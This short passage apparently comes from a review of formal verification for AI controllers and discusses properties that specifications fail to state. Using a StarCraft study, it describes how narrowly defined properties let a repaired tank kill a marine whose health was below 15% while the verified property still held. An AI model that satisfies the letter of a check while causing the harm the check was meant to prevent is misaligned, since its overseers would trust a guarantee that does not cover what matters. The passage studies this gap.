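### Properties that nobody stated

Ernest and colleagues call identifying and developing specifications one of the most difficult and important parts of verification. Kohler and colleagues describe choosing queries that cover all the risks as an open problem. The capture-the-flag experiment showed that checking a specification by eye is also unreliable.

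Translating a property from words into numbers can also leave gaps. In the StarCraft study, "not under attack" became a damage rate of exactly 0, so the proof about healing doesn't cover a healthy marine taking very slight damage. The third property protects marines only if the weakest one in range has between 15% and 40% of full health. In the team's demonstration, the repaired tank fired at enemies around a marine whose health was below 15%, and killed the marine without violating the property.
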